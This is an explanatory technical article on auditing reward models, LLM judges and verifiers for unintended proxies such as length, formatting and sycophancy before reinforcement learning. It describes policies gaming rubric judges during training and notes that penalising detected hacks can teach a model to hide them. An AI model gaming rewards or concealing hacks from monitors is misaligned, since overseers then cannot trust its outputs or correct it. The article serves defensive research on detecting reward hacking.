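# Testing a reward signal for unintended proxies before reinforcement learning

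## What is being tested, and why before training

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language-model training in which the model writes responses, a grading system gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. The reward stands in for a quality that is hard to measure directly, such as how helpful an answer is or whether code does what the user asked for. It may track that quality closely, or it may track something easier to achieve that tends to accompany the quality, such as length, formatting or a quirk of the grader. Developers can test which it tracks before they train on the reward.

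Length is the most familiar case. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that their reward models' scores correlated strongly with answer length. The models may have rewarded length itself, in which case padding an answer would raise its score, or they may have rewarded detail, which takes more words. Either would produce the same correlation, and Singhal and colleagues allowed that length may be legitimate to optimise where it reflects informativeness. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested the difference more directly by changing the text. A GPT-4 judge preferred an original answer to the same answer pasted three times over, while answers with more information won more often. Newer reward models can also err in the opposite direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*,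 found several that give lower scores to correct answers for being wordy.

### How a reward is made

A reward model is a language model that developers have altered to output a single score for a prompt and a response. To train it, they collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and people (or another model) mark the better one in each pair. The scores are then fitted to those choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and describes paired comparisons in general. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out as follows. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that the first response wins is

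$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises a response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Reward-model training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, averaged over the data, where $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ is the one the annotator rejected. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities or the loss, so a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

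The formula uses only which response won, not why it won. If the more detailed answer in every training pair was also the longer one, models that score detail, word count or a mix of the two could fit the data equally well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that, in general, many reward functions explain the same preference data and a larger sample does not remove the ambiguity.

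Instead of using preference data, developers can use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade responses, usually against a rubric (a written list of criteria), and use the grade as the reward. This suits open-ended tasks such as creative writing or health advice, where no program can check the answer. However, any tendencies the judge already has also affect the reward. Researchers have documented judges that give higher grades to answers that are wordy, agree with the user or contain self-praise.

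A verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects an answer as correct, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing a final number with a known solution. Style has less effect on its decisions. But a verifier checks only part of what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check on the final answer gives the same reward to careful reasoning and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two language models from the company Xiaomi, describes a security training task that involved reproducing a known bug by making a program crash. Large C and C++ projects can crash in dozens of ways, so a verifier that accepted any crash would have rewarded crashes caused by other bugs. Xiaomi's verifier accepts a crash only if both the type of fault and its location match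 the original bug report.

### How training uses the reward

The model in training is the policy: a distribution over possible responses to each prompt. At each step the system samples responses from the policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored well. The numbers are large. Each step in *MiMo-V2.6* used 1,568 prompts with 16 responses to each, about 25,000 responses in all. A standard statement of what the training tries to maximise is

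$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \Big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy $\pi$. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures, in nats (units of information), how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to that starting point, leaving it less free to pursue reward. Most accounts include the penalty, but the loss Xiaomi published for its own runs omits it.

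This objective has an exact solution, and the solution explains why small flaws in a reward deserve attention:

$$\pi^{\star}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose the starting policy produces two equally good answers equally often, and the reward model gives one of them 0.2 points extra for its bullet points. With $\beta = 0.05$, the exact solution makes the bulleted answer $e^{4}$, or about 55, times as likely as the other. Real training stops short of that solution but moves toward it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.2 amounts to a preference of 55 to 45, and it would reverse the ranking only of pairs already within 0.2 points of each other, so the usual check on a reward model, its accuracy at picking the better response in a pair, could easily miss this bias. Lamparth and colleagues make a stronger version of this point,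 that two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still train different policies, because the solution depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

### Target, proxy, bias and noise

The intended target is the quality that the designers want the reward to measure. A proxy is a feature that correlates with the target in the data but that a policy can increase without improving the target. Length, for example, can be a proxy for detail, but padding increases length without adding detail. Reward hacking means gaining reward in ways that do not serve the target. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a developer's report on a model for office work, excludes ordinary errors and unfinished work from this category unless the agent uses them to influence the evaluation. Over-optimisation means training past the point where true quality starts to fall while the reward keeps rising, a pattern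 that researchers have measured repeatedly. A policy can hack a reward without reaching that point if quality stays the same while the reward rises.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score of an LLM judge as a sum, and the same sum serves for other rewards:

$$r(x,y) \;=\; r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) \;+\; B(x,y) \;+\; \varepsilon.$$

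Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the score that the response deserves on the intended target, $B$ is the combined effect of the grader's biases, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking occurs when the average of $B$ rises during training while the average of $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ stays flat or falls. With a reward in actual use, developers see only the total and have to infer the parts. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted the bias themselves in their experiments by adding 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a chosen feature, such as self-praise, appeared in the response. They could then follow the added bias and the judge's original score separately.

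The test therefore compares rival explanations of the same scores. In the length case, the reward model may be rewarding detail or it may be rewarding length itself. Both explanations predict similar scores for ordinary answers, so the developer finds or writes answers for which the predictions differ. An answer padded with repetition should score well only if the model rewards length, and a terse answer full of specifics should score well only if it rewards detail. The developer then checks which explanation better predicts the scores. Often both will hold to some degree, in which case the developer estimates how much each contributes.

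Noise limits how small an effect the test can detect. Xiaomi's team decided against an LLM judge for the bug-reproduction task because it gave different verdicts on the same submission across runs. Repeated grading averages out this kind of variation, but it takes more grading runs and doesn't remove a bias that is present every time.

Designers must partly decide for themselves whether an effect belongs in $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ or in $B$. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often rate a thorough answer above a brief and vague one. A reward uncorrelated with length might therefore be wrong. Fein and colleagues chose a narrower standard for their mathematics questions, under which length alone should not change an answer's reward when its correctness is held fixed. This standard is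 easier to defend, but it requires a task where correctness is easy to establish.

### What the test needs and what it returns

The developer needs to be able to submit any response and see its score. Some methods also use a reward model's internal activations, which requires access to the weights. The developer also needs a sample of responses to score, called the audit distribution. This sample should resemble what the policy will write during training, but it can only resemble what the policy writes beforehand.

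The developer then makes two lists of features. The endorsed list contains features the designers have agreed the reward may depend on, and the suspect list contains features it might depend on but should not. Many suspect features are simple to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks used for bold text. Accuracy and helpfulness are harder to measure, so the developer needs some trusted labels for them, either from experts or from a more careful grading process than is practical during training. These labels provide an estimate of $r_{\mathrm{true}}$, often called a gold reward, for at least part of the sample. The reward scores cannot provide this estimate because good responses and exploitative ones can both score high, as *Adversarial Reward Auditing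 for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) notes.

The test produces a ranking of explanations, each with a margin of uncertainty. For example, it might show that accuracy explains most of the variation in scores, that length explains some of the rest, and that the effect of bold text is too small to distinguish from zero. The result applies only to the features on the lists and the responses in the sample, and training will produce responses that the sample did not contain, so a good result does not guarantee that the reward signal is free of unintended proxies.

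### Why test early

A full training run is expensive. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models and $0.9 million for the smaller. Lambert gives 147,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and four weeks on 200 GPUs for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open American reasoning model. If a flaw in the reward is found only at the end of such a run, much of that money has gone into teaching the model the flaw. A test on 25,000 responses would take about as much sampling and grading as one training step at Xiaomi's scale. Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects during training can also teach a model to hide them.

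Some flaws can also be found before training begins. *Occamy-1.0* reports an audit of 4,352 records of agents at work that confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all from repeated attempts at the same task. It attributes the hacking mainly to defects in task data and grading systems, not to strategic deception by the model. Four cases are few, and the paper limits this conclusion to models of the size studied, but checking a task can reveal whether it is defective.

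Monitoring is still necessary after early testing. Xiaomi's team screened its environments before training and kept auditing the agents' work throughout, because a policy changes during training and may start to exploit shortcuts that the screening missed.

### The order of the steps

No standard procedure goes by the name of a "hack-detection scan". The methods come from separate lines of work on reward models, LLM judges, verifiers and training environments, and their authors use different names for them. "Scan" is a convenient word for the whole set of tests that a developer runs before training to learn which features explain the reward. Put in a workable order, the steps are these:

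1. Write the endorsed list and the suspect list, before looking at any scores.
2. Measure how well each listed feature explains the scores on the sample.
3. Change one feature at a time and hold the rest of the response fixed, to learn whether the score depends on that feature or only varies alongside it.
4. Search for proxies that are on neither list.
5. Estimate which of the flaws training will exploit, given how often the starting policy already produces the pattern and how often the grader rewards it.
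6. Repair the reward, restrict its use or accept the risk, and test again after any repair, since removing one proxy can shift the pressure of training onto another.

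## Writing the list of endorsed targets and the list of suspects

Suppose a test shows that an extra 100 words raise a response's reward by half a point. This is a fault if length is on the suspect list, but it suggests that the reward works as intended if the designers have endorsed thoroughness and agreed to accept length as a proxy for it. More measurement can't settle which applies, because the two cases differ only in what the designers wanted.

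A scan that uses both lists can end in three ways:

- Endorsed features explain the reward. Apart from noise, nearly all the variation in scores goes with features that the designers agreed to reward, and the reward passes for the responses tested.
- Suspect features explain a material part of the reward, even among responses that are equal on the endorsed features. The developer then has a named flaw to repair.
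- Neither list explains the reward. It may follow a target that nobody wrote down or a proxy that nobody suspected, and the developer has to search for unlisted features before deciding anything.

Most rewards will show a mixture of endorsed and suspect effects, so it helps to write down in advance how large a suspect effect would be acceptable. Terms vary between research groups. For example, the SEAL method uses the terms "target features" for endorsed targets and "spoiler features" for suspects.

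Some researchers do without a suspect list. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that irrelevant features are too numerous to list, while the features that determine quality are few. They had a language model list the quality features, such as factuality and relevance, and rewrite answers to be better or worse on each. They then trained a reward model to prefer the better versions. To discourage reliance on anything else, they also paired answers with an unrelated question and trained the model to score them equally. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4%. This is a good reason to write the endorsed list first. But a suspect list is still useful to a developer testing an existing reward, who needs to know which unendorsed feature, such as length, to correct for.

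### What an entry contains

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion in their rubrics a weight, a description, a set of required elements, expected keywords and a method of verification. An entry for a scan needs similar precision. It should name the feature, how to measure it, the direction in which it should move the reward, the range in which more is better, and the prompts to which it applies. Three entries for a general assistant might look like this:

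| | Factual correctness | Length | Bulleted formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Endorsed | Suspect | Endorsed for some prompts, suspect for the rest |
| Measure | Share of checkable claims that an expert or a reference source confirms | Characters in the final answer | Number of lines that begin with a list marker |
| Expected effect | Positive | None, if correctness and coverage are equal | Positive where the content is a list, otherwise none |
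| Range in which more is better | Up to 100% | None | Up to one bullet per step or item |
| Prompts | Questions with checkable answers | All, except prompts that set a length | Endorsed for instructions and comparisons |

The designers need an entry for coverage as well as factual correctness, because a response consisting of one true sentence would score 100% on correctness. The coverage measure could be the share of the points in an expert's answer that the response includes. The length measure should exclude any reasoning the model writes before its answer, because the user may never read that reasoning. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, describes a length adjustment that counts characters in this way. Bulleted formatting belongs on both lists because its value depends on the prompt. Bullets help a reader follow a recipe but add little to a one-sentence answer.

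### Where the entries come from

Existing rubrics are the most direct source of endorsed targets. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, is one of the largest. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces some of the criteria for answering a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer earns 9 points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 for not recommending professional help if symptoms worsen or numbness develops. Designers should review criteria like these before adopting them, since good advice on posture may not need to mention phone calls. The points also indicate which criteria matter more. For example, *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark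 on women's health, deducts 5 points for failing a safety criterion and 1 for failing a formatting criterion.

A model specification is a document that sets out how a developer wants its models to behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as covering honesty, factuality, personality and style. OpenAI includes factual accuracy in its basic standards of competence and gives default guidance on formatting, such as using neat bullet points. The prohibitions in a specification supply suspects. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, lists a rule against sycophancy, so agreement with the user's stated opinion belongs on the suspect list.

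For a reward model trained on human choices, the instructions to the annotators show what those choices were meant to measure. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators for HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, scored each response from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness. A single score leaves each annotator to decide how much weight to give detail and formatting, so it adds few precise entries to the list of endorsed targets.

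Records of earlier hacks are the best source of suspects that nobody would otherwise think of. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same problem. The investigation also found similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A developer can put such words on the suspect list for the next reward, with an exception for prompts about animals or folklore.

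### What an incomplete endorsed list costs

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. An LLM judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria marked as met. In each domain, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other settings the same. A panel of three models not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, evaluated the results. The three come from different model families, which reduces the risk that one family's biases determine the outcome.

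The design separates two faults. In a verifier failure, the training judge credits a criterion that the response does not meet. The panel can detect this by applying the same rubric to the same response. In a rubric limitation, the response meets the criteria but is still worse. The researchers tested for this by having the panel compare answers from the trained and untrained models twice, once with the rubric and once without it.

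Signs of verifier failure appeared before training. On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both domains. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and when it disagreed, it was usually too generous. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts credited a criterion that the panel rejected, and 4.4% rejected one that the panel credited.

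During training, Mahmoud and colleagues tracked what they call the exploitation rate, at checkpoints 25 iterations apart:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}.$$

The sums run over all criteria, and $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $J_t$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. The rate is the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel considers undeserved. Under the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise under the weak judge in medicine.

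HealthBench, which was independent of both the training judges and the panel, gave the same ordering. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They measured how closely the policy's ordinary answers resembled those it wrote with the rubric in view. Under the weak judge, this resemblance stopped increasing midway through training, while the training reward kept rising.

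The four runs produced 53,447 undeserved credits. In 36.0% of them, the judge accepted only part of a compound requirement, such as one of two conditions. In 34.6% it credited something the response did not state, and in 29.4% it matched the criterion too loosely. These proportions barely differed between the judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may be ordinary disagreement, because it matched human experts about as well as the panel's members did.

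A better judge did not fix the rubric's limitation. In the medical run with the strong judge, panel members preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. Average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

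Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics left out. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of faults such as false statements. After training, the model met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, but its score on the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to absence (22.5%), and overall quality fell less on its prompts, by 0.24 points. This fits their explanation, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one training run per setting.

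These criteria amount to a list of endorsed targets. A scan that used them could have attributed the strong judge's reward to endorsed features and passed it, even though training on that reward made the answers worse. The missing entries concerned accuracy and relevance, which the designers of a medical assistant would surely have endorsed if asked.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal but attributes it more to how the reward adds up the criteria. In a sum, a reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about urgent care, and it is much easier to produce. Training on medical rubrics raised a small model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers grouped the original criteria, without rewording them, and gave credit only if every criterion in a group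 was met, the score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 34.9, about a third of the loss. Grouping helped much less in science, and even the best medical variant stayed well below the untrained model, so missing criteria may still account for part of the drop.

The two studies suggest conflicting approaches to compound criteria. Splitting a criterion makes each part easier for a judge to check, but a policy can then earn credit for the easy parts alone. Designers can measure the parts separately in a scan and still make the reward depend on all of them together.

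### Preventing and repairing a faulty list

Designers can look for missing targets by taking each endorsed feature and describing a bad answer that would have it. If the feature is "mentions when to see a doctor", the bad answer might bury an emergency referral under pages of general advice. They then list that failure as a separate entry. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies this idea by attaching to each group of criteria a failure clause that cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. Before training, adding a needless high-risk test to an answer changed the ordinary reward by only 0.3 points, less than a harmless paraphrase did, but lowered the reward with failure clauses by 5.8 points.

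A comparison like the one by Mahmoud and colleagues can also reveal missing entries before training. The developer picks pairs of answers that the rubric scores very differently and has experts choose the better answer in each pair without seeing the rubric. If they often choose the lower-scoring answer, the list is probably incomplete. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes revising the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, while keeping the rubric's original requirements. This can catch failures that nobody foresaw, but by then the policy has already trained on the flawed reward.

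Broad targets cause a different problem, because almost any proxy can pass as an example of them. OpenAI wanted its Nerdy personality to be playful, and a metaphor about goblins is playful. The habit of using such metaphors also spread to prompts without the personality. If "playful" had been the only endorsed feature, a scan could have treated creature words as evidence that the reward was working as intended. Designers should break a broad target into features that two people could score separately and mostly agree on, such as whether a joke relates to the question. They should also limit how often a feature should appear, because even a welcome metaphor should not be in every answer.

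A list can also fail if the team changes it after the scan. Suppose a team finds that bullets raise the reward, remembers that users like structure, and moves bullets to the endorsed list. The argument may be sound, but a team that can make it after seeing the scores can excuse almost any result. The team should therefore fix and date both lists, with a reason for each entry, before scoring any responses. If the results show that an entry was wrong, the team should report the verdict under the original list, write a new version, and test it on responses that it has not yet scored, so that the revised entry can still fail.

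The target is hard to define when annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers studied samples of these disagreements by hand and found that verbosity played a part in 38% of them in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and formatting in 20% and 32%. Reward models trained on such data still tended to favour one response strongly, as if the annotators had agreed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some annotators may have no stable preference and produce an answer only because the task requires one.

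A majority vote would hide these differences. It is better to keep the individual judgements and run the scan separately on pairs where annotators agree and pairs where they disagree. If the disagreement comes from different needs, the designers can write separate entries, for example for specialists and for beginners. If it is a matter of taste, they have to choose a default and record that they chose it. Asking the same annotators some of the questions again would show whether their answers are stable enough to support an entry.

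### Should length or confidence ever be endorsed?

Length can reasonably be endorsed within limits, because very short answers can leave out things the user needs. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a medical question-answering system, reports scores for 525 of the system's answers to HealthBench Professional, a version of the benchmark based on clinicians' questions. Answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average rubric score, 0.47, compared with 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000 characters and 0.71 for those between 4,000 and 5,000. These were answers to different questions, so length may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a rule that shorter is always better would have been wrong for this system.

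The first reason to suspect length is that a policy can easily add words. HealthBench Professional deducts about 2.9 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. According to *KMed-31B Technical Report*, that model's answers on the benchmark averaged about 4,400 characters, which works out to a deduction of about 7 points. Practising clinicians write far less. The expert answers collected for *WHBench* average 94 words, while typical model answers run from 200 to 500. But limiting length does not necessarily restore quality. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a training variant that made answers 42% shorter raised the physicians' score only from 26.0 to 27.1, and the policy still had no incentive to get the important decision right.

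The first Model Spec, as quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, included an instruction to be thorough but efficient. A scan can follow it by listing coverage, measured directly, as an endorsed target and length as a suspect. If measuring coverage directly is impractical, length can stand in for it, but only up to a stated limit for each type of prompt and with a check for padding. Endorsing length without a limit would approve the behaviour the scan is meant to detect.

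Confidence is harder to classify, because users benefit from a direct answer when the model has good grounds for one. But a model can sound confident about a false claim as easily as a true one, and a judge that can't check the claim may reward the confident tone. The Model Spec rules that thezvi lists include expressing uncertainty, which is another reason not to endorse confidence for its own sake.

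Designers can endorse a match between confidence and correctness. A confident statement should then raise the reward if it is true and lower it if it is false, so the scan needs trusted labels for correctness. Where a response gives a probability $p$, a simple measure is $1-(p-z)^2$, with $z=1$ if the claim is true and $z=0$ if it is false. A claim stated with 90% confidence scores 0.99 if true and 0.19 if false. A model gets the highest average score by stating its actual probability of being right. Most responses express confidence in words, so designers would first have to agree on what probabilities phrases such as "almost certainly" represent. A confident tone should remain a suspect wherever correctness is unknown.

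## Measuring which features explain the scores

Once both lists are fixed, the developer can score a sample of responses and estimate how much of the variation in the scores is associated with each feature. The usual tool is linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of features that best predicts the score. It takes little compute because it needs no training run, and it can handle dozens of features at once. But it measures only association. If the long answers in the sample also tend to be the good ones, how the regression divides credit between length and quality depends heavily on how accurately the developer has measured each.

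### Fitting the regression

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the policy that is about to be trained, and have the grader score them all.
2. Label every response on every feature in both lists. The labels for accuracy and coverage should not come from the grader itself, because its own biases would then look like quality.
3. Centre the scores and the labels. From each value, subtract its average over the responses to the same prompt.
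4. Fit the centred scores to the centred features, using only some of the prompts.
5. On the remaining prompts, compare how well the scores can be predicted from the endorsed features, from the suspects, and from both together.

The equation fitted in step 4 is

$$r_{ij}-\bar r_i \;=\; \sum_k \beta_k\,\big(f_{ijk}-\bar f_{ik}\big) \;+\; e_{ij}.$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the score of response $j$ to prompt $i$, $f_{ijk}$ is that response's value on feature $k$, and a bar marks an average over the responses to the prompt. The coefficient $\beta_k$ estimates how much the score changes when feature $k$ rises by one unit and the other listed features stay the same. The residual $e_{ij}$ is the part the features don't explain.

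The developer centres the data because training depends on differences between responses to the same prompt. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) describes this for GRPO, a common training algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards. If a grader gives 5 extra points to every answer to an easy question, those points have no effect on what the policy learns from that question.

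Without centring, such differences can hide a bias. Suppose a grader gives low scores to all answers to hard mathematics questions, and these answers are also the longest in the sample. Across the whole sample, long answers would have low scores, even if the longest answer to each question received the highest score for that question.

Centring is the wrong choice if the developer also uses the scores to pick the best responses from a whole dataset. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this with six reward models by subtracting from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. The order of responses within each prompt stayed the same, but the average helpfulness of the top 30% fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

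The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variance in scores that the features predict. Adding features, even irrelevant ones, can only raise $R^2$ on the data used for fitting, so the comparison in step 5 has to use new prompts. This matters most when the lists are long. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), for example, lists 70 possible spurious features for its creative-writing task. If adding the suspects to the endorsed features barely improves the prediction, the endorsed features can account for the suspects' correlation with the reward. If both lists together predict little, grading the same responses twice helps show whether the cause is an unlisted feature or noise. If an LLM judge's two sets of centred grades correlate at 0.8, no set of features could explain more than about 80% of the variance in either set.

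Each coefficient is an average over prompts, so it can hide opposite effects. In the experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, the reward was a language model's estimate of how satisfied a user would be. Half of the simulated users wanted approval for harmful choices, such as taking up smoking to stay thin, and the other half were more cautious. Encouraging the user's plan could raise the reward for the first half and lower it for the second, so a regression on all the prompts might find no effect. The developer should therefore fit the regression separately for each important type of prompt.

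### An example with two overlapping features

Suppose the developer has one suspect, length, and one endorsed feature, quality as labelled by experts. In this invented example, the centred reward has a correlation of 0.7 with length and 0.6 with quality, and length and quality have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. If all three are measured in standard deviations, the coefficients are

$$\beta_{\text{length}}=\frac{0.7-0.6\times 0.6}{1-0.6^2}=0.53, \qquad \beta_{\text{quality}}=\frac{0.6-0.7\times 0.6}{1-0.6^2}=0.28.$$

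Among responses with the same quality label, one that is a standard deviation longer scores 0.53 standard deviations higher. Length appears to have almost twice the weight of quality.

It is less clear how much of the variance to attribute to each feature. Length alone explains 49% of the variance in the scores ($0.7^2$), quality alone explains 36% ($0.6^2$), and the two together explain 54%. Adding length to quality therefore gains 18 points, and adding quality to length gains 5. Either feature could account for the other 31 points. More responses of the same kind would make these estimates more precise, but would not show how to divide the 31 points.

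Some analysts first remove from the scores everything the suspected proxy predicts, then measure how much of the remaining variation quality explains. This credits length with all 31 points that length and quality share. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* acknowledges that the procedure also removes real differences in quality that correlate with a spurious feature, and treats the results as conservative.

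Length and quality can overlap almost completely. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of rubrics and human preferences as ways to assess quality, the longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of cases. No regression on such data could separate the two features. The researchers generated new outputs to reverse the difference in length and had annotators judge the pairs again, but they still could not fully isolate length bias, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis.

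### Errors in the quality labels

The example has so far assumed that the experts' labels are exact. A program can count characters without error, but two experts often disagree about quality. The reliability of a set of labels is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between responses rather than error. The developer can estimate reliability by having two people label the same responses independently and calculating the correlation between their centred labels.

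Random errors in a label weaken its correlation with everything else. To correct for this, the developer divides each correlation that involves quality by the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.7, both correlations of 0.6 become 0.72, and the correlation between reward and length stays at 0.7. The same formulas then give different results:

| | Labels taken as exact | Corrected for a reliability of 0.7 |
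|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for length | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Coefficient for quality | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Variance explained by both | 54% | 59% |
| Due to length alone | 18 points | 7 points |
| Due to quality alone | 5 points | 10 points |
| Due to neither separately | 31 points | 42 points |

After the correction, quality has the larger weight instead of length. The uncorrected regression overestimated the weight of length because length partly captured differences in quality that the labels missed. The two coefficients are equal at a label reliability of about 0.73, and the coefficient for length would be zero at 0.51. A developer who knows only that the reliability is between 0.6 and 0.8 can't tell from these data which feature matters more.

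This error usually makes a reward look worse than it is, because most suspects are easy to count while most endorsed targets are hard to judge. Averaging several labels for each response reduces the error. If two labellers each have a reliability of 0.7 and their errors are independent, the average of their labels has a reliability of 0.82.

The correction does not work if the expert labellers share a bias. If they favour long answers, as the grader does, their quality labels would partly reflect length, and the regression would attribute some of length's effect to quality. The labellers would also agree with each other more often, so their labels would look more reliable. The developer can check for this by padding some answers and seeing whether the labellers rate them higher.

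### SEAL: a regression on a public reward model

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) applied a regression of this kind to 160,800 pairs of dialogues released by the AI company Anthropic. In each pair, a person had chosen the dialogue with the more helpful or less harmful final response. The paper examined two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. One was trained on three other datasets and the other on those three plus Anthropic's data, so the difference between them suggests the effect of training on Anthropic's data.

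GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, labelled each dialogue on 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were targets. The other 17 were suspects, including eloquence and positive sentiment. The regression was

$$r(t_i^{*}) \;=\; \alpha_i \;+\; \sum_{\tau}\beta_\tau\, t_i^{*}(\tau) \;+\; \varepsilon_i,$$

where $t_i^{*}$ is either dialogue in pair $i$, and $t_i^{*}(\tau)$ is 1 if the dialogue has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it does not. Each pair has its own constant, $\alpha_i$, which absorbs whatever the two dialogues share and so does the work of centring. Revel and colleagues call $\beta_\tau$ the feature imprint.

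The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first reward model and 2.09 in the second, on scales that ran from roughly −8 to 7. The first model therefore gave harmless dialogues lower scores than harmful ones whose other labels were the same, and the second gave them much higher scores. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on Anthropic's data apparently moved weight from eloquence, a suspect feature, to harmlessness, a target feature, though eloquence still raised the reward.

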